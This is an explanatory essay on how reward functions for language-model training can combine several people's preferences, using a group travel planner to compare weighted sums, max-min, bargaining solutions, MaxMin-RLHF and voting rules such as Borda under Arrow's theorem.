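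Harsanyi replied that Sen accepted the sum but refused to call it welfare, and he described this refusal as an elaborate "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks this misses Sen's point but defends Harsanyi anyway. She argues that words like "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory. Asking whether utility is really well-being is like asking whether a cube "twice as big" has twice the width or twice the volume, so she thinks Harsanyi was entitled to pick a meaning.

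Others have tried to answer the objection mathematically. Sen wanted a proof that allows people's utilities to be specified independently while the weights stay the same, and Mongin (1994) extended the theorem from one set of individual preferences to many. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) added assumptions linking Harsanyi's utilities to those in the classical utilitarian sum. Greaves replies that such assumptions presuppose the independent measure of well-being whose existence is in doubt.

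Her defence is persuasive for utilities derived from preferences between gambles, but scores for travel plans aren't derived that way. Zheng and colleagues cite Harsanyi for their weighted sum, yet their scores come from checking requirements and using a judge model to assess preferences. The theorem supports adding these scores only if, for instance, a plan rated 5 is as good for a traveller as an even chance of getting a plan rated 1 or a plan rated 9. Nobody appears to have tested this, so adding the scores is a reasonable convention that hasn't been shown to follow from the theorem.

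### How much depends on the weights

Even with suitable scores, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so doubling one traveller's numbers and halving her weight leaves the group's ranking unchanged. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining an impartial observer who chooses without knowing which member of the group she will be, with an equal chance of being each. Her expected utility is the average of the group's utilities. But equal weights count people equally only if their scores are on a common scale.

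Du's two-person table shows how much is at stake. Option C gives You 1 point and Other 9, while D gives each of them 4. If You has weight *w* and Other has the remaining 1 − *w*,

score of C = *w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 8*w*
score of D = 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4

C wins when *w* is below 5/8, D wins when it is above, and they tie at exactly 5/8. No other option beats both at any weight. Given the same ratings, a developer who counts the two people equally (a weight of 1/2) picks C, and one who thinks You should count twice as much as Other (a weight of 2/3) picks D.

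The threshold is different for training because GRPO compares each plan with the group's average score, which for these five options is 4.2 − 2*w*. C stays above that average until *w* reaches 0.8. When *w* is between 5/8 and 0.8, D is the best plan, but training on this group would still make C more likely, though it would reinforce D more strongly. A modest correction to the weights can therefore change which plan scores highest while training still reinforces the previous best plan.

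### How DecompR sets the weights

Zheng and colleagues' method, DecompR, bases its weights on the idea from bargaining theory that people who give up more by joining a group should have more priority in it. Ideally, the developer would base each traveller's weight on how much less satisfied she is with a joint plan than with a plan made for her alone. Making these extra plans takes a lot of computation, so DecompR uses the difficulty of each traveller's requirements as a stand-in.

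Before anyone scores a plan, a parser reads the request and the travellers' profiles. It lists each traveller's hard constraints (such as no hiking), soft preferences (such as quiet places) and conflicts with the others. Fixed rules turn the list into a difficulty score *d*ᵢ:

*d*ᵢ = restrictiveness of hard constraints + γ × restrictiveness of soft preferences + β × conflict with others

The discounts γ and β lie between 0 and 1, so a soft preference counts for less than an equally restrictive hard constraint. A softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive weights summing to one, then converts the difficulty scores:

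*w*ᵢ = exp(*d*ᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*d*ⱼ ÷ τ)

The setting τ controls how unequal the weights are. A very large τ makes them nearly equal, and a very small one gives almost all the weight to the traveller with the highest difficulty score.

Next, DecompR scores each plan for one traveller at a time, so the evaluator never has to balance people against each other. DecompR uses the most reliable evidence available, with external tools verifying facts, software checking the constraints, and a language model judging the soft preferences. A further checklist of subjective points makes up at most 20 per cent of a traveller's score. Finally, software multiplies each score by the traveller's weight and adds the results.

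The invented plan that scored 0.72 with equal weights and 0.55 with unequal ones comes from Zheng and colleagues' illustration of this procedure:

| Traveller | Requirements | Difficulty | Weight | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 hard, 2 soft | 5.0 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| B | 0 hard, 2 soft | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| C | 2 hard, 2 soft | 3.0 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

Here γ is 0.5, each requirement counts as one unit and there is no conflict term. A's difficulty is therefore 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. With τ at 2, the exponentials are 12.18 for A, 1.65 for B and 4.48 for C. Dividing each by their total, 18.31, gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The plan's reward is 0.67 × 0.40 + 0.09 × 0.95 + 0.24 × 0.80, or about 0.55.

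GRPO only compares plans, so a lower score for one plan matters only when there is another to compare it with. Suppose a second plan satisfies A, B and C to degrees of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.65. The first plan scores higher under equal weights, 0.72 to 0.68, but the second scores higher under DecompR's weights, 0.63 to 0.55. In their training run, Zheng and colleagues set τ to 5, which makes the weights much less unequal (0.47, 0.21 and 0.32 for the same three travellers). The second plan still scores higher, but only by 0.66 to 0.64.

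Unequal weights made DecompR's scores only slightly less stable. When Zheng and colleagues recalculated the scores from their rewording experiment with unequal weights (τ = 5), the variance for eight travellers was 0.75, compared with 0.72 for equal weights.

### What training with DecompR achieved

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a steadier reward produces a better planner. They first trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to imitate a stronger model's plans. They then applied GRPO on 6,000 requests, once with each reward, and kept the best version from the first 400 steps of each run. Each planner attempted the 650 test tasks three times.

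DecompR scored higher on both main measures. Group utility, the travellers' average score, was 7.07, against 6.50 for the planner trained on a judge's overall score and 6.17 before GRPO. Group fairness, which compares the worst-served traveller with the best-served, was 49.82, against 46.42 with the overall score and 48.11 before GRPO. Unlike the overall score, the rubric and the checklist, DecompR improved both measures over the planner before GRPO.

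Zheng and colleagues say that the advantage grows with difficulty. Their own results support this for fairness but not for utility:

| Tasks | Utility, DecompR | Utility, overall score | Lead | Fairness, DecompR | Fairness, overall score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (200) | 5.94 | 5.34 | 11.2% | 60.10 | 58.52 | 2.7% |
| Medium (250) | 7.35 | 6.68 | 10.0% | 49.58 | 45.20 | 9.7% |
| Hard (200) | 7.85 | 7.42 | 5.8% | 39.84 | 35.82 | 11.2% |

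The utility lead is about half as large on hard tasks as on easy ones. From medium to hard tasks, the fairness lead grows as a percentage but falls slightly in points, from 4.38 to 4.02. On easy tasks, DecompR left fairness slightly below its level before GRPO (60.50). Zheng and colleagues give no margins of error, and the three attempts repeat the test rather than the training, so they don't show how much the results would change with a second training run.

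The larger problem is that the cause of the gains is unclear. DecompR differs from an overall score in at least three ways: it scores each traveller separately, it replaces some of the judge's work with tools and software checks, and it fixes unequal weights in advance. Zheng and colleagues measured the stability of separate scoring with equal weights but did not train a planner with it, so we can't tell how much the unequal weights contributed to the gains.

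More accurate scoring is a likelier explanation for the gain in group utility than unequal weights, because group utility counts all travellers equally and a reward that favours some of them has no obvious advantage on that measure. It would also fit with the large utility lead on easy tasks, where the travellers conflict less. Unequal weights would most plausibly help with fairness on medium and hard tasks, but more accurate scoring could also raise fairness there by catching failures that an overall judgement misses. One more training run, with equal weights and everything else unchanged, would largely settle whether the unequal weights contribute to the gains.

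### Whether demanding travellers should count for more

DecompR's weights are easiest to justify for someone like the traveller who cannot hike. She didn't choose her constraint, many popular outings exclude her, and a planner that maximizes the plain average could choose the mountain and leave her at the hotel if the other two would enjoy it enough. Zheng and colleagues want to prevent hard-to-satisfy needs from being "silently sacrificed", and giving those needs extra weight makes this less likely.

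But a difficulty score measures how much a requirement restricts the plan, not how much it matters. A traveller who insists on a luxury hotel, a private car and dinner at eight has three restrictive constraints, while a traveller with a severe nut allergy may have one. The allergic traveller gets less weight unless the parser treats the allergy as far more restrictive than each of the other demands. The weights alone don't protect her, though a developer can do so by rejecting any plan that violates the allergy constraint.

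A person's difficulty score can also be a poor guide to how much they sacrifice. Someone with four strict requirements may lose nothing by joining the group if the others are happy with the same things, while someone with one mild preference may have to give it up entirely. The conflict term is meant to catch such cases, but Zheng and colleagues don't compare the difficulty scores with the losses they are supposed to represent. They say only that the weights "may not be uniquely correct".

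The weights also change from one request to the next, even for the same people. If a traveller lists more requirements for the second of two trips, her satisfaction counts for more on that trip. In Pitis's version of the theorem, the weights stay constant across situations. A developer could defend the change if a point of satisfaction meant more to the traveller on the second trip, but a longer list of requirements is weak evidence of that.

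A rule that rewards long lists gives people a reason to write them. In the three-traveller example, suppose B calls both of his soft preferences hard constraints. His difficulty rises from 1 to 2 and his weight from 0.09 to 0.14, although his preferences haven't changed. With τ at 5, his weight rises less, from 0.21 to 0.25. The benchmark can't show whether real travellers would do this, because its simulated travellers gain nothing by exaggerating. A developer could reduce the temptation by giving extra weight only for needs that somebody can verify, such as limited mobility, or by capping the weight that one traveller's list can add. Raising τ would also help, but it would reduce the weight of the traveller who cannot hike.

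## Giving priority to the worst-off or to balanced gains

DecompR derives each traveller's weight from her requirements, before anyone knows how well a plan will serve her. Supporters of the third view let priority depend on the outcome instead, so a traveller counts for more when the plan serves her badly.

Critics of adding satisfaction scores object that enough gains for other people can outweigh any loss to one person. Suppose a mountain weekend gives three travellers 0, 10 and 10 points, and a weekend in the city gives each of them 6. The mountain has the higher total, 20 against 18, but the traveller who cannot hike would spend the weekend at the hotel. All three have to share one plan, and she can reasonably refuse the mountain because she would lose 6 points compared with the city, while each of the others would give up only 4 by choosing the city. The higher total doesn't answer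 her objection, because no single traveller experiences it.

This argument compares complaints one person at a time, which isn't quite the same as helping whoever is worst off. In Du's table, moving from D (4, 4) to C (1, 9) takes 3 points from You, while moving from C to D takes 5 from Other. If a complaint depends on how much a person loses, Other's is bigger and C should win. D wins only if a complaint depends on how badly off a person ends up.

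### The max-min rule and leximin

The max-min rule fits the second reading, since its reward is the lowest satisfaction score. It gives the mountain a reward of 0 and the city a reward of 6. *Optimal Voting* (2026) calls this approach Rawlsian, though John Rawls argued for giving priority to the worst-off in a society's basic institutions, not in every shared decision.

Fixed weights can't always reproduce the rule's choices. Suppose the available plans are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Max-min picks the balanced plan, but no fixed weights would, because under any weights that sum to one, the balanced plan scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) make the point more generally in *FairDICE*, that weighted sums cannot capture goals of this kind, and offer a method that pursues such goals directly from a fixed set of recorded data.

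Max-min ignores everyone except the worst-served person, so it treats (2, 3, 9) and (2, 8, 9) as equally good. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. If one traveller dislikes every plan equally, all the plans may get the same max-min reward during training, leaving GRPO no signal to learn from. Leximin would still rank them, but it doesn't produce a number, so the developer has to convert each plan's rank into a reward.

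Leximin doesn't help when the lowest scores differ slightly, because the person who is hardest to please still effectively dictates the plan. Suppose a reluctant traveller dislikes both plans, getting 1 point from X and 1.1 from Y, while the other two travellers get 8 each from X and 2 each from Y. Max-min and leximin both choose Y, which gives the reluctant traveller an extra tenth of a point but leaves the other two six points worse off each.

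One reply is to guarantee everyone a minimum, or floor, and to maximize the total among the plans that meet it. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses thresholds similarly, to express the wish for a model with no obvious drawback on any objective. In Du's table, a floor of 2 rules out C and makes D the best plan, while with a floor of 1, C is best because it has the highest total. Floors suit needs such as avoiding stairs, where a plan fails below some natural point. They work less well for the reluctant traveller, who can't reach a floor of 2 under X or Y. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, describe a rule that first raises scores up to their thresholds and only then counts anything above them. With a floor of 2 for everyone, Y still ranks higher under that rule, because the reluctant traveller's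 tenth of a point lies below the floor and the other two travellers' extra points lie above it.

Capping the priority of the worst-off works better here. The reward could mix the average with the minimum:

reward = (1 − λ) × average + λ × minimum, with λ between 0 and 1

C then scores 5 − 4λ and D scores 4, so they tie at λ = 1/4. There, the worse-off person has a weight of 5/8, the same threshold as with fixed weights, except that the extra weight now goes to whoever is worse off. Y beats X only if λ is above about 0.975.

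### One parameter between the average and the minimum

Another way to soften the rule is to choose something between the average and the minimum. *Optimal Voting* does this with the power mean, which has a single parameter *p*:

reward = ((*u*₁ᵖ + *u*₂ᵖ + … + *u*ₙᵖ) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

At *p* = 1, the power mean is the average of the scores. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. As *p* approaches minus infinity, it becomes the lowest score.

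| *p* | C (1, 9) | D (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 5 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 4 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 1 | 4 |

The two plans tie at *p* = 1/2, because ((√1 + √9) ÷ 2)² = 4. C scores higher when *p* is above 1/2 and D scores higher when it is below, so the developer's choice of *p* determines the plan.

*Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) points out that maximizing a power mean is equivalent to maximizing the sum of transformed scores. The tie occurs because the transformation at *p* = 1/2 is the square root, so raising You from 1 to 4 adds one unit to the sum, and so does raising Other from 4 to 9. A point thus counts for less the better off its recipient already is. A developer can therefore choose *p* by asking how many points a well-served traveller should give up so that a badly served one gains three. For the reluctant traveller, even quite low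 values of *p* give a sensible answer, since Y beats X only once *p* drops to about −3.

Changing *p* again affects training more gradually than it affects which plan wins. If GRPO compares Du's five options using the geometric mean, D has the highest advantage (+1.22), but C is still above average (+0.47), so the planner also learns to write more plans like C. C's advantage turns negative only when *p* is below about −0.56. Two formulas that rank the plans identically can also have different effects on training. Using the product as the reward instead of its square root lowers C's advantage from +0.47 to +0.30.

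The power mean also depends on where the rating scale starts. If both people's ratings were one point higher throughout, C would be (2, 10) and D (5, 5), and at *p* = 1/2 C would win by 5.24 to 5. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a family of rules without this weakness:

reward = (1 ÷ α) × log(average of exp(α*u*ᵢ))

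The rule gives the average score at α = 0 and approaches the minimum as α falls towards minus infinity. Park and colleagues justify it with six axioms. Three are fairly technical or uncontroversial: more satisfaction is better, it doesn't matter which person has which score, and small changes in scores have small effects. The fourth is that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it, and the fifth is that adding the same amount to everyone's score never changes the choice. The sixth, the Pigou–Dalton principle, favours transfers from the better-off to the worse-off, and only values of α at or below zero satisfy it.

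The drawback is that the rule's choice depends on the scale's unit. With ratings out of 10, C and D tie at an α of about −0.13, and the rule picks C at an α of −0.05. If the same ratings are rescaled to be out of 100, it picks D at that α.

Smith and colleagues soften max-min by treating gains and losses differently. One of their functions turns a gain of *x* into log(*x* + 1) and a loss of *x* into 1 − exp(*x*), then adds the results. Under this function, a loss of three points for one person outweighs a gain of three for each of thirteen others. They softened max-min partly because a system with dozens of objectives and the option of doing nothing would usually do nothing under the strict version, since almost every action makes something worse. A large group of travellers would have the same problem if staying at home were an option. In tests on small grid worlds, agents using this function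 learned faster than agents using a threshold rule, but their objectives were finishing a task and avoiding side effects, not satisfying different people.

### Gains over a fallback

Bargaining theory starts from what each person would get if the group failed to agree. This fallback, or disagreement point, might be staying at home or travelling alone. If *d*ᵢ is person *i*'s fallback, the Nash bargaining solution picks the plan with the largest product of gains, considering only plans that leave nobody below their fallback:

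(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)

With both fallbacks at 0, this Nash product is 9 for C and 16 for D, so D wins. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), designers have to specify the fallback but usually leave it implicit. The choice of fallback can change which option wins. If You would get 0 alone and Other would get 3, C scores 1 × 6 = 6 and D scores 4 × 1 = 4. With You's fallback still at 0, C wins whenever Other's fallback is above 7/3. People with good alternatives therefore get better terms. Negotiations often work this way, but the principle is doubtful for a traveller whose limited mobility leaves her with few alternatives.

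The product is also zero whenever somebody gains nothing. *GTAlign* (2025), which rewards a language model with the geometric mean of the user's welfare and the model's own, treats this as an advantage because it penalizes neglecting either side. For a group of eight it could be a problem, because if every sampled plan leaves somebody with no gain, all of them score 0 and GRPO has no basis for favoring a plan that nearly benefits everyone over a much worse one.

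The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution needs a second reference point, the best result *m*ᵢ that each person could get from any feasible plan. It measures gains as fractions of what was possible and picks the plan whose lowest fraction is highest:

lowest of (*u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ) ÷ (*m*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)

In Du's table, with both fallbacks set to zero, You can get at most 4 and Other at most 9. C gives You 1/4 of that maximum and Other all of theirs, while D gives You the full maximum and Other 4/9 of theirs, so D wins.

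*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* compares the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions using an example in which two agents divide a pie. The first agent's satisfaction equals its share *x*, and the second's is √(1 − *x*). Giving the first agent 75 per cent of the pie maximises total satisfaction, with 0.75 for the first agent and 0.50 for the second. The Nash solution gives the first agent 67 per cent, with satisfactions of 0.67 and 0.58. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 62 per cent, which makes both satisfactions 0.62.

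Nash assumed that removing plans nobody would have chosen shouldn't change the choice. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) explains that Kalai–Smorodinsky drops this assumption. For example, the plans (5, 8) and (8, 5) tie under both solutions. Adding a plan worth (10, 0) raises the first person's maximum to 10, and Kalai–Smorodinsky now prefers (8, 5), even though nobody would seriously propose the new plan. A developer who estimated the maximums from the plans in one GRPO group would make each plan's reward depend on which other plans the model happened to write. Planning separately for each traveller would avoid this, but DecompR's difficulty scores are meant to make that extra planning unnecessary.

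Without such fractions, a rule can leave one group worse off than a simple baseline, as an experiment with prediction models shows. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) used a single model to predict income from age for white and non-white workers in North Dakota. The possible improvement over the baseline was about ten times larger for non-white workers. Minimizing the larger of the two groups' shortfalls from their own best models captured 82 per cent of the possible improvement for non-white workers but left white workers worse off than the baseline, at −74 per cent. Kalai–Smorodinsky gave both groups 57 per cent of their possible improvement. In Du's table, minimizing the largest shortfall picks C, whose largest shortfall is 3 points, over D, whose largest is 5. This is the reading on which Other has the bigger complaint.

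Neither these fractions nor the Nash product depends on the units of anyone's scale, but max-min requires comparing people's satisfaction levels directly.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Language-model researchers adopted the max-min rule largely through *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one reward model on pooled comparisons of answers from many people. Chakraborty and colleagues prove what they call an impossibility result about this practice.

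Suppose a fifth of the annotators prefer the shorter of two answers 90 per cent of the time, and the rest prefer it 30 per cent of the time. The pooled rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, so a reward model that fits the pooled data favours the longer answer. The pooled rate is 0.48 below the minority's rate, and this gap equals the difference between the two groups' rates (0.6) multiplied by the majority's share of the annotators (0.8). Under the theorem, too, a group's loss is bound to be larger when its preferences are more distinctive and when it makes up less of the data.

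The theorem defines that loss relative to a model tailored to the group. When groups want different things, every shared policy, including a max-min policy, does worse than the tailored model for at least one group. The result shows that sharing one reward causes a loss, but not that max-min is the right way to distribute it.

The method has two stages. It first assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts her choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats. Then it finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, trains the policy a little for that group, and checks again. Because the method averages over prompts before taking the minimum, a good answer to one prompt can offset a bad answer to another. This doesn't help three friends sharing a single weekend, since they have no other prompt to offset a bad result.

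Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with opposing tastes. With equal groups, a single reward model predicted the two groups' choices with 66.8 and 70.4 per cent accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 71.6 per cent for the majority and 42.0 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing. They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the original model. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won, by the first and second group's tastes, for three pairs of groups:

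| Reward | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Compared with the ten-to-one policy, max-min raised the minority's score by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's. But its reward models appear to have been trained on equal numbers of users from each group, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Against that row, the second group gains 8 points in one pair and only 2 or 3 in the others, on a test with just 50 prompts. Much of the benefit may therefore come from balanced data.

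### Small groups and noisy minimums

Later work has mostly kept the goal and changed how the software finds and serves the worst-off group. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) handles overlapping groups, whose number grows quickly with the number of traits (ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 combinations). The survey *RLHF* (2025) describes a method that skips the reward model and shifts weight during training towards the groups whose recorded preferences the policy fits worst. However, poor fit doesn't always mean that a group is badly served, because a group whose members answer inconsistently will be fitted poorly whatever the policy does.

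The main correction to MaxMin-RLHF is *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025), which found that the method serves a minority poorly when that minority is small. In a replication of one MaxMin-RLHF experiment, the minority needed a share of about 20 per cent to come near parity with the majority. This happens because each group's reward model learns only from that group's data, so the policy may be optimised for a bad estimate of what the minority wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* instead uses everyone's data to learn features that all groups share, and uses each group's own data only to learn its weights on those features.

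One experiment simulated a majority that wanted brief answers to school mathematics problems and a minority that wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score, which was 0.415 for a policy trained on the true rewards.

| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
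| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing features helped small minorities a great deal, but separate models did better when the minority's share was 15 per cent or more. In a second experiment, on film reviews, shared features did better at every minority size tested. A travel planner is likely to face the harder case of a small minority, because a traveller with an unusual need will resemble few people in the training data. Such a traveller is also the one a plan is most likely to fail.

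Mukherjee and colleagues also calculate how much data is enough to identify the worst-served group. This amount is roughly proportional to the inverse fourth power of the gap between that group and the next worst-served, so halving the gap raises it about sixteenfold. This may matter less in practice, because confusing two groups does the least harm when the policy serves them almost equally well.

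Noise in the satisfaction scores can make the minimum unreliable even when the groups are known. If one of eight travellers is clearly the worst served, the minimum carries the full error in her score, and its variance is eight times that of the average, assuming independent errors of equal size. Noise also biases the minimum against balanced plans. Suppose each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. If a plan truly gives all eight travellers 5 points, its lowest measured score will be about 3.6 on average, because at least one of the eight errors is usually well below zero. If a plan gives one traveller 4 and the others 9, its lowest measured score will average about 4.0. A planner trained on these scores would tend to choose the second plan, although its worst-off traveller is worse off. Averaging three independent scores for each traveller would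 put the two plans in the right order on average. Mixing the average into the reward would also reduce the problem, but it would give the worst-off less priority.

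## Counting votes instead of adding satisfaction scores

The sum and the max-min rule both treat one person's 4 as equal to another's. In Du's table, C beats D by 10 points to 8. If You had doubled every rating, C would total 11 and D 12, so D would win although nobody's preferences had changed. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, object to adding rewards for this reason. A person's behaviour can reveal which plans she prefers, but it looks the same whether or not her numbers are doubled.

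A ballot avoids the problem because it records only which plans a person prefers over others. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should borrow from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. Researchers in that field have proved which properties each voting rule has, so a developer can know in advance whether, for example, a rule ever overrules a unanimous preference. Conitzer and colleagues expect that choosing a rule deliberately will lead to fairer systems and broader public acceptance.

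One proposal adds a step to RLHF. Normally one evaluator ranks the answers to each prompt, and a reward model learns from those rankings. In the proposed version, a jury ranks the same answers, a voting rule merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. The proposal also includes a version without reward training, in which the system writes many candidate answers, predicts how each stakeholder would rate them, holds a simulated vote and returns the winner.

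The Borda count is one way to merge rankings. Each person's ballot gives an option one point for every option it beats and half a point for every tie. Du's ratings produce these scores:

| Option | Points from You | Points from Other | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 3.5 | 2.5 | **6** |
| E | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

D wins under Borda, as it does under max-min, but Borda gives the worse-off person no priority. It counts C as Other's first choice and ignores that Other rates C more than twice as high as D. With Borda scores as the reward, GRPO would give D an advantage of +1.45 and C +0.73, so training would make both more likely.

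### Arrow's theorem

Both people prefer D to E, so E cannot win, but including it still changes the result. If E is removed, C and D tie at 4 points each, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that ranking rules can avoid this kind of dependence only at a high price. As Conitzer and colleagues state his theorem, it asks four things of a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

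- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and transitive, so it compares every pair and contains no loops.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X and Y. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

When there are at least three options, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

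A reward gives every plan a number, so the ranking it produces is always complete and transitive. A developer who builds a reward from rankings therefore can't give up the second condition, and few would want to overrule a unanimous group or appoint a dictator. Most voting rules, including Borda, give up the fourth condition instead. The theorem doesn't apply to adding satisfaction scores, because scores contain information that rankings lack. Adding scores meets the score version of all four conditions, but it assumes that people's scores are comparable.

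Dai and Fleisig warn in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) against concluding from Arrow's theorem that public input into AI is hopeless. They point out that the conditions that matter depend on the decision. Giving up the fourth condition matters for a planner because the options are whatever plans the model happens to write. Conitzer and colleagues note that chatbots often produce near-copies of the same answer, known as clones, and that Borda handles clones badly. Suppose the planner also writes two slightly worse versions of C, which both people rank directly below it. C's score rises to 9 and D's only to 8, so C now wins. Some other voting rules are immune to clones.

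### The voting rule inside ordinary reward learning

Many developers already use something close to the Borda count without having chosen it. The usual way to learn a reward from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

probability of preferring X to Y = exp(*r*(X)) ÷ (exp(*r*(X)) + exp(*r*(Y)))

Here *r*(X) is the reward of X. When two options have equal rewards, people are equally likely to choose either one. When X's reward is higher by log 2, or about 0.69, people choose X two times out of three. The software pools everyone's comparisons and searches for the rewards that make them most probable.

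Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted rewards rank the options in the same order as the Borda count. At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each option as it actually had, so an option with more wins must have a higher reward. If annotators compare every pair equally often, an option's wins are its Borda score. Fitted to the preferences of Du's two people, the model would rank D first, then C, then B, with A and E tied for last.

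The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can take any value for each option. In practice, some pairs are compared more often than others, which can change the winner even if nobody's opinion changes.

The Bradley-Terry model makes sense if the annotators are like-minded and differ only by random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it also ranks options by average satisfaction when people disagree, as long as the disagreement follows the same pattern for every option. That condition is unlikely to hold for the Fuzhou trip, since the travellers would disagree much more about a mountain walk than about a hotel breakfast.

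### Majority cycles

Suppose the first traveller ranks the old town above the beach and the beach above the market. The second ranks the beach first, then the market, then the old town. The third ranks the market first, then the old town, then the beach. By two votes to one, the group prefers the old town to the beach, the beach to the market, and the market to the old town.

No single reward can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to score the old town above the beach, the beach above the market, and the market above the old town. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) expresses this conflict using the Bradley-Terry model. Each two-thirds majority corresponds to a reward difference of log 2, so the differences around the loop should add up to 3 log 2. But the differences around any loop must add up to zero. The best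 fit gives all three plans the same reward, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from.

When a cycle is less symmetrical, voting rules may pick different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, shown here with the options renamed:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

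X beats Y by 12 votes to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. Borda picks Z, with 25 points against 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first-place votes, and X then beats Y. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, X over Y, and picks Y. So each of the three rules picks a different option.

One way out is to choose at random. The maximal lotteries rule sets each plan's probability so that, whatever plan somebody proposes instead, the votes for it would not on average outnumber the votes against it. For the three travellers, each plan gets a probability of one third. For the 23 voters, the probabilities are 3/11 for X, 7/11 for Y and 1/11 for Z, so Borda's winner, Z, is the least likely to be chosen. If somebody proposes X instead of the lottery, X beats Y by one vote and loses to Z by seven, but the lottery is seven times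 as likely to pick Y as Z, so the votes for and against X balance on average.

A language model already picks among possible answers at random, so it can carry out a lottery. But training it to maximize a fixed reward favours only the top-scoring plan, unless plans tie. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains the policy to do well in comparisons against the strongest rival policy. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that this amounts to maximal lotteries when nothing else limits the policy. The developer then has a score for each pair of plans rather than for each plan.

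Lotteries don't settle Du's example, where C and D get one vote each, because choosing C, choosing D, and picking randomly between them with any odds all qualify. In the three travellers' cycle, whichever plan the lottery draws is somebody's last choice. If there is only one weekend, all that traveller gets in return is having had a chance of a better plan before the draw.

### Rewards for plans nobody has voted on

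Dai and Fleisig also note that an election has a fixed list of candidates, which voters usually rank in full, whereas a reward model has to score answers that nobody has seen. The model learns from comparisons in which each person judged only a few answers, and it scores new ones by their features, such as the number of famous sights in an itinerary.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear social choice, their term for the case where the reward must be a weighted sum of features. They test two requirements. Pareto optimality means that if everyone prefers one plan to another, the reward must rank that plan higher. Pairwise majority consistency means that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of plans, and some weighted sum of the features can produce that ranking, the learned reward must produce it.

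They prove that the Bradley-Terry fit fails both, even with complete rankings from everyone. So does any fit that minimizes a loss from a broad class of convex functions, which includes most of those in common use. Their counterexample has six options, and it translates into travel plans as follows:

| Plan | Famous sights | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 |
| P′ | 2.9 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 2 |
| Q′ | 1.9 | 2 |
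| R | 1 | 1 |
| R′ | 0.9 | 1.05 |

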